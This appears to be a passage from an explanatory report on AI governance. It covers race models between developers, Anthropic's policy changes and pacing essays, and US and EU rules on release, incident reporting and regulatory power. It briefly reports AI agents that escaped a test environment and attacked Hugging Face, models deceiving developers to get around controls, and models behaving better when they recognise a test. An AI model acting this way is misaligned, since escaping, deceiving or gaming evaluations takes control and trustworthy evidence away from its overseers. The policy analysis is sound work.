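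There is also evidence that checks can work. The Michigan researchers tested a tool their own hospital was using and published a result that embarrassed its supplier, Epic, whose next version addressed several faults that outside studies had found. In Australia, the Solicitor-General's advice ended a practice within about two months, after three years of public criticism and tribunal decisions had failed to end it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has since implemented the royal commission's recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. It thinks these changes should be enough to prevent the same kind of corruption, but they haven't yet been tested in a comparable situation.

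In both successful cases, the reviewers had access to the facts and were willing to state an unwelcome conclusion. The Ombudsman lacked the facts because an official had misled him, but the royal commission also criticised his office for not getting outside legal advice. Legal duties to test and document a system can give honest staff the time and authority to investigate it. They do less to restrain managers who have already decided to go ahead, unless someone outside those managers' control can see the evidence and stop the system.

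## How competition changes the decision

An AI company that delays a model for six months may lose customers to a competitor, possibly a less careful one, whereas a hospital that spends six more months testing a sepsis alarm won't lose its patients to a hospital that tests less. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who later joined Anthropic, used the term "deployment problem" for the dilemma of a company that is about to build a very powerful system. The company could cause a catastrophe by moving fast, but if it moves slowly, someone less cautious may cause one instead. Karnofsky compared the situation to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could kill all the runners.

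Suppose Northmoor's next model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if the company releases it today, and a 1% chance if its engineers first spend six weeks on safeguards. A rival's model has a 4% chance, and only the first release affects the risk. If q is the chance that the rival releases first during the delay, the risk from waiting is 4q + (1 − q), or 1 + 3q, per cent. That is below 2% when q is less than one third, in which case Northmoor should wait.

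Northmoor can't know these numbers, and its managers have a reason to misjudge them. If they believe the rival's model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk from waiting becomes (1 + 9q)%, and even a one-in-eight chance of being overtaken justifies releasing today. Karnofsky warned that a developer could easily convince itself that its systems were safer than everyone else's.

He also hoped that careful developers would change the race itself, for example by making agreements with competitors or merging with them. He didn't expect ordinary commercial incentives to bring this about.

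### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and m and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

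A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All the teams therefore choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team then cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

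- Its chance of winning rises by ε/m. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The cut therefore gains it εse/m.
- It would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The cut therefore costs it ε/n.

Teams keep cutting safety as long as the gain exceeds the loss. They stop when se/m = 1/n, which gives a safety level of s = m/(ne). If m/(ne) is greater than 1, they take every precaution. In either case, no team can do better by changing only its own safety level, a situation economists call a Nash equilibrium.

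Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With m and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, or 50% and 80%. The paper also has formulas for teams that know more about capabilities, which give the last two rows of this table:

| Whose capability each team knows (m = 1) | Enmity | Disaster with two teams | Disaster with five teams |
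|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Nobody's | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 67% | 83% |

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When teams do have information, it can be safer for all of them to know everyone's capability than for each to know only its own, provided enmity is low and skill matters little.

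The table also makes mergers look attractive, and the paper recommends encouraging them. But the model leaves out what a merged team might do with its power. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

The exact percentages mean little, because nobody has measured m or e for real companies. The formula is more useful for showing the direction of each factor's effect, though even that depends on several assumptions.

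In the race model, safety work always slows a developer down, but some safety work makes a product better, since customers will pay more for an AI model that stays within its instructions. The race model also has a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies release new models every few months and often compete for a short period of high sales. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who says that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay is expensive.

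Another assumption, that the teams lose everything in a disaster, makes them too careful, whereas a real company may expect most of the harm to fall on other people. Finally, the teams can't make agreements or check each other's precautions, and nobody punishes them for cutting precautions.

### When one developer holds back

Companies often argue that a developer can't make the world safer by holding back alone. We can work out that case from the assumptions Armstrong and colleagues make, although they don't do so themselves.

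When m and e both equal 1 and two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50%. If one team then commits to total safety while the other stays at 0.5, the chance falls to about 44%, even though the safer team wins only one race in eight.

The other team now has an easier race, so it can be more careful too. At safety level s, its chance of winning is 1 − s²/2 and its expected benefit is s(1 − s²/2), which is greatest when s is about 0.82. If it chooses that level, the chance of disaster falls to about 12%. But it will do so only if it believes the careful team will keep its commitment, and the careful team could now improve its own chances by cutting safety again.

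The result changes if the rival's safety level stays at a reckless 0.2 whatever anyone else does. If the careful team chooses total safety, it wins 2% of its races and the chance of disaster is 78%. If it lowers its own safety to 0.5, it wins about 25% and the chance of disaster falls to 73%. The argument for staying competitive therefore depends on rivals being both careless and unlikely to change, and a company that makes it should have evidence for both.

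### Cooperation between rivals

In a 2019 paper on cooperation, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, then working with OpenAI, agreed that competition could lead companies to invest too little in safety, but treated this as a collective action problem that companies could solve. Cooperation becomes more likely when companies trust each other, gain more from cooperating, lose less if a rival cheats, gain less by cheating themselves, and all suffer if cooperation fails.

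Suppose Northmoor and a rival can each wait for better safeguards or rush. Each gains 10 if both wait and 4 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gains 12 and the other gains 2. Each company does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush and gain 4 rather than 10.

Now suppose that lawsuits and lost customers reduce the reward for rushing alone to 8. A company that expects its rival to wait does better by waiting too. If q is the chance that the rival waits, waiting is worth 2 + 8q on average and rushing is worth 4 + 4q, so Northmoor should wait if q is above one half. Both companies can therefore choose to wait out of self-interest, provided each has good reason to believe the other will wait.

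This is consistent with the finding that information is dangerous, because Armstrong and colleagues considered what teams know about each other's capabilities, whereas cooperation depends on what they know about each other's precautions. An outside evaluator could confirm that Northmoor was keeping its promised safeguards without publishing how powerful its next model was. Keeping the two kinds of information separate would be difficult in practice, because a good description of the safeguards often reveals what they are meant to contain.

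### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Some companies' safety rules already take into account what rivals do. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that reducing its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Two companies with this rule couldn't keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because neither could go below the other, but a third company without the rule could lower the standard for both.

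In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the commitment to pause training if safety measures fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's explanation that, if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

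Under the new policy, Anthropic will publish safety plans and risk reports, and will separate what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member preferred this flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would be tempted, and a company in a race can expect to be tempted too.

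Karnofsky argued for the change from inside Anthropic, and his earlier writing helps to explain why. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he compared companies' safety commitments to the first version of a product, which they should try out, criticise and improve, because waiting for mature research could take decades. This is a good reason to correct a badly chosen threshold but a weaker reason to remove the consequence of crossing one, since a rival can't rely on a promise that a company may withdraw when competition increases.

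thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new policy as allowing Anthropic to release a potentially unsafe model if another company has already done so. He credits Anthropic with admitting the change in advance, but thinks that breaking the promise made future cooperation harder, both among companies and with governments. That cost would remain even if Anthropic was right that it couldn't safely pause alone.

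According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow development by itself without help from regulators. Anthropic and OpenAI have since slowed development on their own for weeks at a time, which is much easier than stopping until a safety problem is solved.

### Calls to slow down

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, proposed that companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry control the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else.

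OpenAI then made the same commitment. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman also supported independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing didn't mean stopping innovation. OpenAI had copied a competitor's safety practice within days, which the race model doesn't allow for. But thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

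Amodei calls this kind of copying a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. By his account, after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

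Amodei doesn't give figures, and thezvi notes that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Other developers did adopt safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, which gives the general idea some independent support. They could also copy Anthropic when it weakened its framework.

Amodei acknowledges that the strategy has a drawback. Leading gives Anthropic more influence over other companies, but it also speeds up the field. thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore encourages two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers the best current safety practices far too weak to justify encouraging both.

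Holding back has also had mixed results. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022 because it wasn't sure it wanted to start a race. He thought the delay had real commercial consequences and shaped the company's culture. OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway, so Anthropic's restraint postponed the race by a few months at most.

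### What Anthropic paused in November

Amodei's November essay also describes delays at Anthropic, which affected different stages of a model's life:

| Stage | What Anthropic held back | Its reason | When the delay ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Pretraining, the first stage of training, of its next model | To protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment | In January, at least six weeks late, or later if Anthropic isn't satisfied |
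| Internal use | Full use of one frontier model by its staff | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | The essay describes this delay in the past tense |
| General release | New frontier models | Its classifiers, which detect misuse, weren't good enough for more capable models | When the classifiers have improved |

News reports often combined the six-week pretraining delay with the release pause. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) applied the six weeks to a model's public release and use by staff, but the passage it quotes from the essay gives the release pause no fixed length. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described a delay in training, although its headline refers to a release. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz,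 2026) correctly linked the six weeks to pretraining.

Anthropic's staff can use stronger models than anyone else has during a pause in releases, but a delay in training postpones the stronger model for them too. Neither measure stopped all of Anthropic's work. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research would continue. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

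Amodei says that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that Chinese models rarely trail them by more than six to 12 months. The six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but less than a quarter of a six-month lead over a Chinese one, so it was a real concession to OpenAI and Google. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful AI first. The delay suggests that Anthropic can slow down for several weeks without letting that happen.

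Nolan reports that Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. These transfers could slow development for longer than the six weeks, and they are harder to reverse than a scheduled date.

Outsiders can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knew the original November date and only Anthropic will decide when the work is good enough. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, which also warned that safety measures could cost it revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even Tech Trenches, a critic, believes that Anthropic delayed something.

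### Rivals and investors

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei's proposals, says that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November. These releases give an idea of what Anthropic risked by waiting, but they don't show that Google was careless. They also came before the essay, so they don't show how Google responded to it.

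OpenAI published its own proposal for shared safety standards on the same day as Amodei's essay. The company said that its pause in September had hurt its competitive position, and that it had to make such decisions without knowing what standards its rivals applied. This is the problem of not knowing q in the Northmoor example. Two companies that would both prefer to wait can still rush if neither can see what the other is doing.

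Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened that day, and WPXI reports that they closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45. If delays reliably raised a company's value, competition would be a much smaller obstacle to safety.

One day's price is poor evidence for that. Investors had already had a month to read about the training delay in the prospectus. Tech Trenches adds that MSCI was including the shares in its stock-market indexes at the end of that day's trading, so funds that follow those indexes had to buy them. Nolan also mentions weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic hadn't confirmed them and some experts doubted them, but they may have attracted buyers. Still, the rise weakens the claim that investors will always force a listed company to hurry.

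### Excuses for haste, and rules that help incumbents

One criticism is that talk of a race gives companies an excuse to do what they already wanted to do. Anthropic can cite less careful rivals when it releases a model, and the prospect of Chinese leadership when it rejects a pause. In an essay about AI in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI, but a company interested only in profit could make all of these arguments.

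Choices that give up an advantage help to distinguish the two motives. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and probably lost much of its several-month lead. That is Anthropic's own estimate, but a company that used rivals only as an excuse would have had little reason to wait so long.

One way to test whether competition is what keeps a company from pausing is to ask what it would do if the race ended. thezvi asks Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it. If Amodei would accept that pause, competition is what stops him. Otherwise, his reasons are the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, and he should defend those directly. Amodei's essay gives all three reasons for opposing a pause but doesn't say which would be enough by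 itself.

Developers can also make the race worse by taking part in it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried but thinks the company's work makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI. Some of Anthropic's former allies now partly agree. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

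The opposite criticism is that calls to slow down protect companies that are already ahead. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Freedom Bunker reports that the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam made a similar objection after Amodei's November essay. He said that only large companies could afford the lawyers such rules would require, and that Amodei had not considered who would restrain the regulator.

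Albergotti, who has covered the industry for years, thinks that Clark and Amodei mean what they say. But sincere people can propose rules that help their own company, so it is better to judge a rule by its effects than by its author's motives. A licence with high fixed legal costs would favour Anthropic over a new competitor. A waiting period for each model that advances the frontier, which Amodei also wants, would mostly restrain the leading companies and give those behind time to catch up. It wouldn't affect a startup like Le Pogam's, which makes AI video tools, unless the startup began training frontier models.

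## What laws and regulators can require or block

A law that bound every developer could remove much of their fear of being overtaken. Laws differ, though, in how much of the release decision they take away from the company. A mild law would require Northmoor to publish its safety rules and test results for Tern. A stricter one would also require an auditor to check whether those documents were accurate, or require Northmoor to tell officials when something went wrong. Northmoor would still decide whether to release Tern under either kind of law. Other laws would give officials power over that decision, by requiring their approval before release or by letting them order Tern withdrawn afterwards.

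Most of the rules in force in December 2026 leave the decision with the developer.

### The American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services quarterly summaries of risk from internal use of their models.

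California can't stop a release under SB 53, but its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. This makes some voluntary promises enforceable, though the company writes them and can change them if it publishes its reasons. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and worries that companies will submit one document for the law and use another for real decisions.

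New York's RAISE Act is similar, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would have forbidden any release that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators dropped that ban from the final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, finds more broadly that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

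In June 2026, Amodei listed Illinois' SB 315 with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation his company had supported. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes such laws as requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. He contrasts them with binding regulation that could block a model.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well California's law is working. Incident reports and internal-risk summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the emergency office's first anonymised account of incidents isn't due until 2027.

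### The European Union

The strictest duties for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this category. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

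The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so officials may not act until people are already using it.

The Act covers internal use less clearly. Its duties mainly apply to models that a company puts on the European market. The Act's introductory text says these duties shouldn't apply to a developer's own model used purely for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

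In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic chose to hold back several models, and the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5. These were the year's best-known delays and withdrawals, and none of them came from the laws above. The Commerce Department's order shows that a government can sometimes stop a release without an AI law, but the company then has fewer rules it can use to predict when officials will act and what evidence they need.

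### What counts as a serious incident

The Commission can respond to a dangerous model only if it knows about the danger. Much therefore depends on Article 3 of the AI Act, which defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
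- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The harm must already have happened, so a near miss doesn't count. The word "irreversible" narrows the definition further. Suppose criminals use Tern to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital restores them from backups three days later. The disruption was serious but not irreversible. Northmoor would have to report it only if it had also led to another result on the list, such as a patient's death or serious harm to a patient. Northmoor might not find out about the attack, since the hospital may not know that the criminals used Tern.

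The list also omits the theft of a model's weights, which could lead to any of the listed harms later. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is meant to fill this gap. Companies that sign it agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, compared with two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* supports a broad reading of the Act, partly because EU courts consider a law's purpose and context as well as its wording. It cites guidelines under which a serious cybersecurity breach may involve the model or its physical infrastructure. A developer that hasn't signed the code could still argue that a voluntary document can't add to the Act's list.

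It's unclear whether OpenAI had to report its agents' July attack on Hugging Face to the Commission. The attack isn't known to have killed anyone, and a website that hosts AI models isn't obviously critical infrastructure. If the agents obtained personal data, regulators might treat the attack as a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Under the broader reading, the agents' escape from their test environment could count as a cybersecurity breach. But the attack itself damaged another company's security, and a lawyer could argue that this wasn't a breach of the model or its infrastructure. OpenAI also never intended to release the research model mainly responsible, so it might not have had to report on that model at all.

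SB 53 deals with one part of this problem better. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But the definition excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to bring out such deception, and lawyers could disagree about whether a hacking test counts as such an evaluation.

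A broader European definition would produce more reports of minor faults, which could make important ones harder to spot. The Commission could reduce that problem by asking for a brief confidential notice whenever a model gains unauthorised access to another system, and a full report only if the notice raises concerns.

### Voluntary reviews in Washington

American developers don't need federal approval to release a model. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or clearance. The administration has since completed the framework, according to an official quoted in CBS News'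 *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a self-regulatory plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set deadlines. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance.

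The controls are meant to stop models from accessing other systems in unexpected ways, so they could prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face before any release. But neither the auditor nor the government gains a legal power to stop a model. The Accord may still have some legal effect. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. If somebody sued a developer for negligence, its failure to hire an auditor might count against it.

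| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Can an outsider stop a release? | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | No | Quarterly risk summaries |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | No | Similar summaries |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | No, by Amodei's description | Amodei's description doesn't mention it |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | In force, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Not beforehand, but the Commission can seek a model's restriction or withdrawal | Limited |
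| US preview framework | Voluntary | No | Concerns models nearing release |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with the first deadlines on 31 December | No | Promised internal controls |

### Bills in Congress

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before its first release, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to test whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model.

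The bill also lets a developer release its model if the government misses the deadline. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but an agency with too few testers would let models through by default. If the rule instead kept models off the market until the agency had finished testing them, officials could block a harmless model by doing nothing.

A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, focuses on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes how its sponsors turned part of a 269-page draft into a bill in seven weeks. The version introduced in July would have barred states from adding new substantive obligations in those areas. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, published a revised outline, but not the full text, that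 would let more protective state laws stand.

Technology companies want a uniform national standard. Matt Schruers, who leads one of their trade groups, argues that inconsistent state laws are especially expensive for small businesses. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia replies that states need to respond to new dangers while Congress debates. He objected to a proposed three-year limit on state action because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

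Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters appear to have given legislators a mandate to act on AI, but that it is unclear what form any action would take.

### Amodei's proposals

In June 2026, Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough. He proposed compulsory outside testing for models above a threshold of computing power, in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. A federal agency could do the testing, or private organisations that the government had authorised and inspected. If the tests found an unacceptable risk, the government could block or deter deployment. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's accompanying framework would tie fines to global revenue and increase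 them for repeat offenders.

His November essay extends these powers to earlier stages of a model's life. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language news report, and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion article, both summarise its five principles. Frontier companies would have to:

- assess a new model's risks when they begin training it or using it internally, as well as when they release it
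- submit to compulsory testing and audits, after which the government could block a release, internal use or further training
- give embedded evaluators nearly the same access as employees
- wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first
- meet the safety and security requirements that a qualified agency had set for each level of ability

An agency could lengthen the waiting period. Under the last principle, officials could block a model because its safeguards hadn't kept up with its abilities, even if it posed no imminent danger. That would turn capability thresholds like OpenAI's into law, with a public agency setting the levels. Amodei doesn't suggest any levels, so it's hard to predict how many models the law would delay.

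He wants any federal law to mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and he says that obeying it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. The second condition matters for harms that the tests miss. If approval gave legal immunity, a developer would have less reason to look for problems after its model passed.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agrees with many of these ideas but doubts that Anthropic will support them in practice. He says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that the only federal bill the company has backed was an October draft that included none of them. According to Common Dreams, that draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Amodei has promised to make the November principles one of his priorities, so Anthropic's response to a strong bill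 would test his sincerity better than the essay does.

### The comparison with aviation

Amodei bases his June proposals on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A new type of airliner needs the FAA's approval before it can carry passengers, and the agency can ground the type later if it proves unsafe. Amodei thinks frontier models are like planes, cars and drugs because they are valuable products that could kill many people if companies design or use them badly.

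The comparison is a good argument for giving someone other than the manufacturer the final say. It also shows why regulators need to be able to reverse an approval. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX, then grounded it for 20 months after two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

Aircraft certification is a limited guide to how an AI regulator would decide what to approve. Aviation engineers have decades of accident records and a detailed understanding of why planes fail. An AI model, unlike an airliner, might recognise a test and behave better during it. Developers may also update a model several times a year, while an approved aircraft design changes slowly. If every small update needed approval, companies might put off fixing faults, but if none did, the model in use could soon differ from the one approved.

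AI can also become dangerous much earlier than a plane can. An unfinished plane in a factory threatens few people outside it, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Amodei's November proposals partly address this by covering training and internal use, and he compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors rather than aircraft inspectors. He has also said that the most powerful systems may become like nuclear material, in which case governments might need stricter controls than the FAA's.

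### Objections to a power to block

Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information they need to use such a power well, and says this is why Anthropic preferred transparency laws in 2023 and 2024. He argues that the risks have since become clear enough to test for. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, disagree. They say nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so judging models one at a time will fail.

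This uncertainty makes a confident approval harder to justify, but it isn't in itself a reason to leave the decision to the company, which has the same uncertain tests and more to gain from a release. The shortage of qualified people is a more practical obstacle. Gottheimer says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, and an agency would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the developers. Licensing private testers could bring in more money to train people, but new testers would still need time to gain experience.

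Westover and Sheffield also fear that a captured regulator would give dangerous work "a stamp of approval". The 737 MAX also illustrates this danger, because the FAA had delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing's own employees. A law can reduce the danger by controlling who chooses the examiner. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the government do the main examinations itself, supervise accredited private verifiers, and eventually assign a verifier to each area of risk. An assigned verifier would have less reason to please the developer, but its staff might still hope to work there later, so the law would also need rules about changing jobs.

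When Amodei published his June proposals, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. A $5 million audit would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that makes $5 billion, but 10% at one that makes $50 million. Amodei replies that his rules are only for frontier companies. That exempts most startups at first, but a fixed computing threshold will cover more of them as chips become cheaper, unless officials keep raising it. SB 53 avoids part of this problem by also considering revenue, but this gives a small company that trains a dangerous model lighter duties.

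A power to block models could also restrict speech and research. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an American appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is less clear whether the amendment also protects a model's weights. Stopping a company from training a model is more intrusive than stopping it from selling one, because the company may lose the chance to learn something harmless or useful. Officials with the power to block dangerous models might also be tempted to block models for their political answers.

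Amodei replied in June by proposing to limit the power to his four risks and add protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Those protections would have to include published reasons, which the order against Fable 5 lacked, and a quick appeal to a court, because a company that wins its case a year later may have lost most of the model's value.

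## Reasons to treat governance as a separate problem

If engineers could build a model that was safe no matter who used it, governing AI would mostly mean checking their work. There are four arguments that better engineering would leave other problems unsolved, though there is a serious objection to each.

### A model can obey the wrong person

The simplest argument starts from a common definition of alignment:

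1. An aligned model does what its operators intend.
2. Some operators intend harm.
3. An aligned model will therefore sometimes do harm, so somebody has to decide who may use it and for what.

Progress on alignment can make misuse worse. A model that misunderstands instructions or gives up halfway is less useful to everyone, including criminals. If Northmoor makes Tern better at following long instructions, Tern also becomes more useful to fraudsters.

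The objection is that the first premise is too narrow, because developers can align a model with their own rules instead of the user's wishes. The model then refuses harmful requests, as GPT-6 Astra usually did in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. Even *Alignment is not all you need*, an essay on the problems that would remain if alignment worked perfectly, grants that alignment might help against misuse if nobody could remove the refusals from the most capable models.

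Alignment can make a model follow a decision about its use, but people have to make that decision first. A model that refuses harmful requests would stop many criminals, but the people who write its rules could exempt themselves. The model could also refuse its own developer's chief executive, but only if the company chose to train it that way.

### Safety depends on where people use the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, doubt that anyone can judge safety by examining a model alone. The two Princeton computer scientists are mainly concerned with misuse, and their argument runs roughly like this:

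1. Whether a model's answer does harm usually depends on who wants it and what they do with it.
2. The model often lacks that information, and an attacker can withhold it.
3. Work on the model alone therefore can't prevent most misuse, so the main defences have to be elsewhere.

Their best example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary note about a deadline. The harm is in the link or attachment, which isn't shown to the model that wrote the email, so the model could refuse all phishing requests only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, people running a disinformation campaign could ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context themselves.

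More information would help a model judge what a user intends. But in *AI as Normal Technology*, a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a model with access to users' personal data would give attackers new ways to steal that data. They would rather strengthen email filters, browsers and the screening of orders for biological materials. They support alignment to reduce harmful answers and hinder casual attackers, but not as the main defence against misuse.

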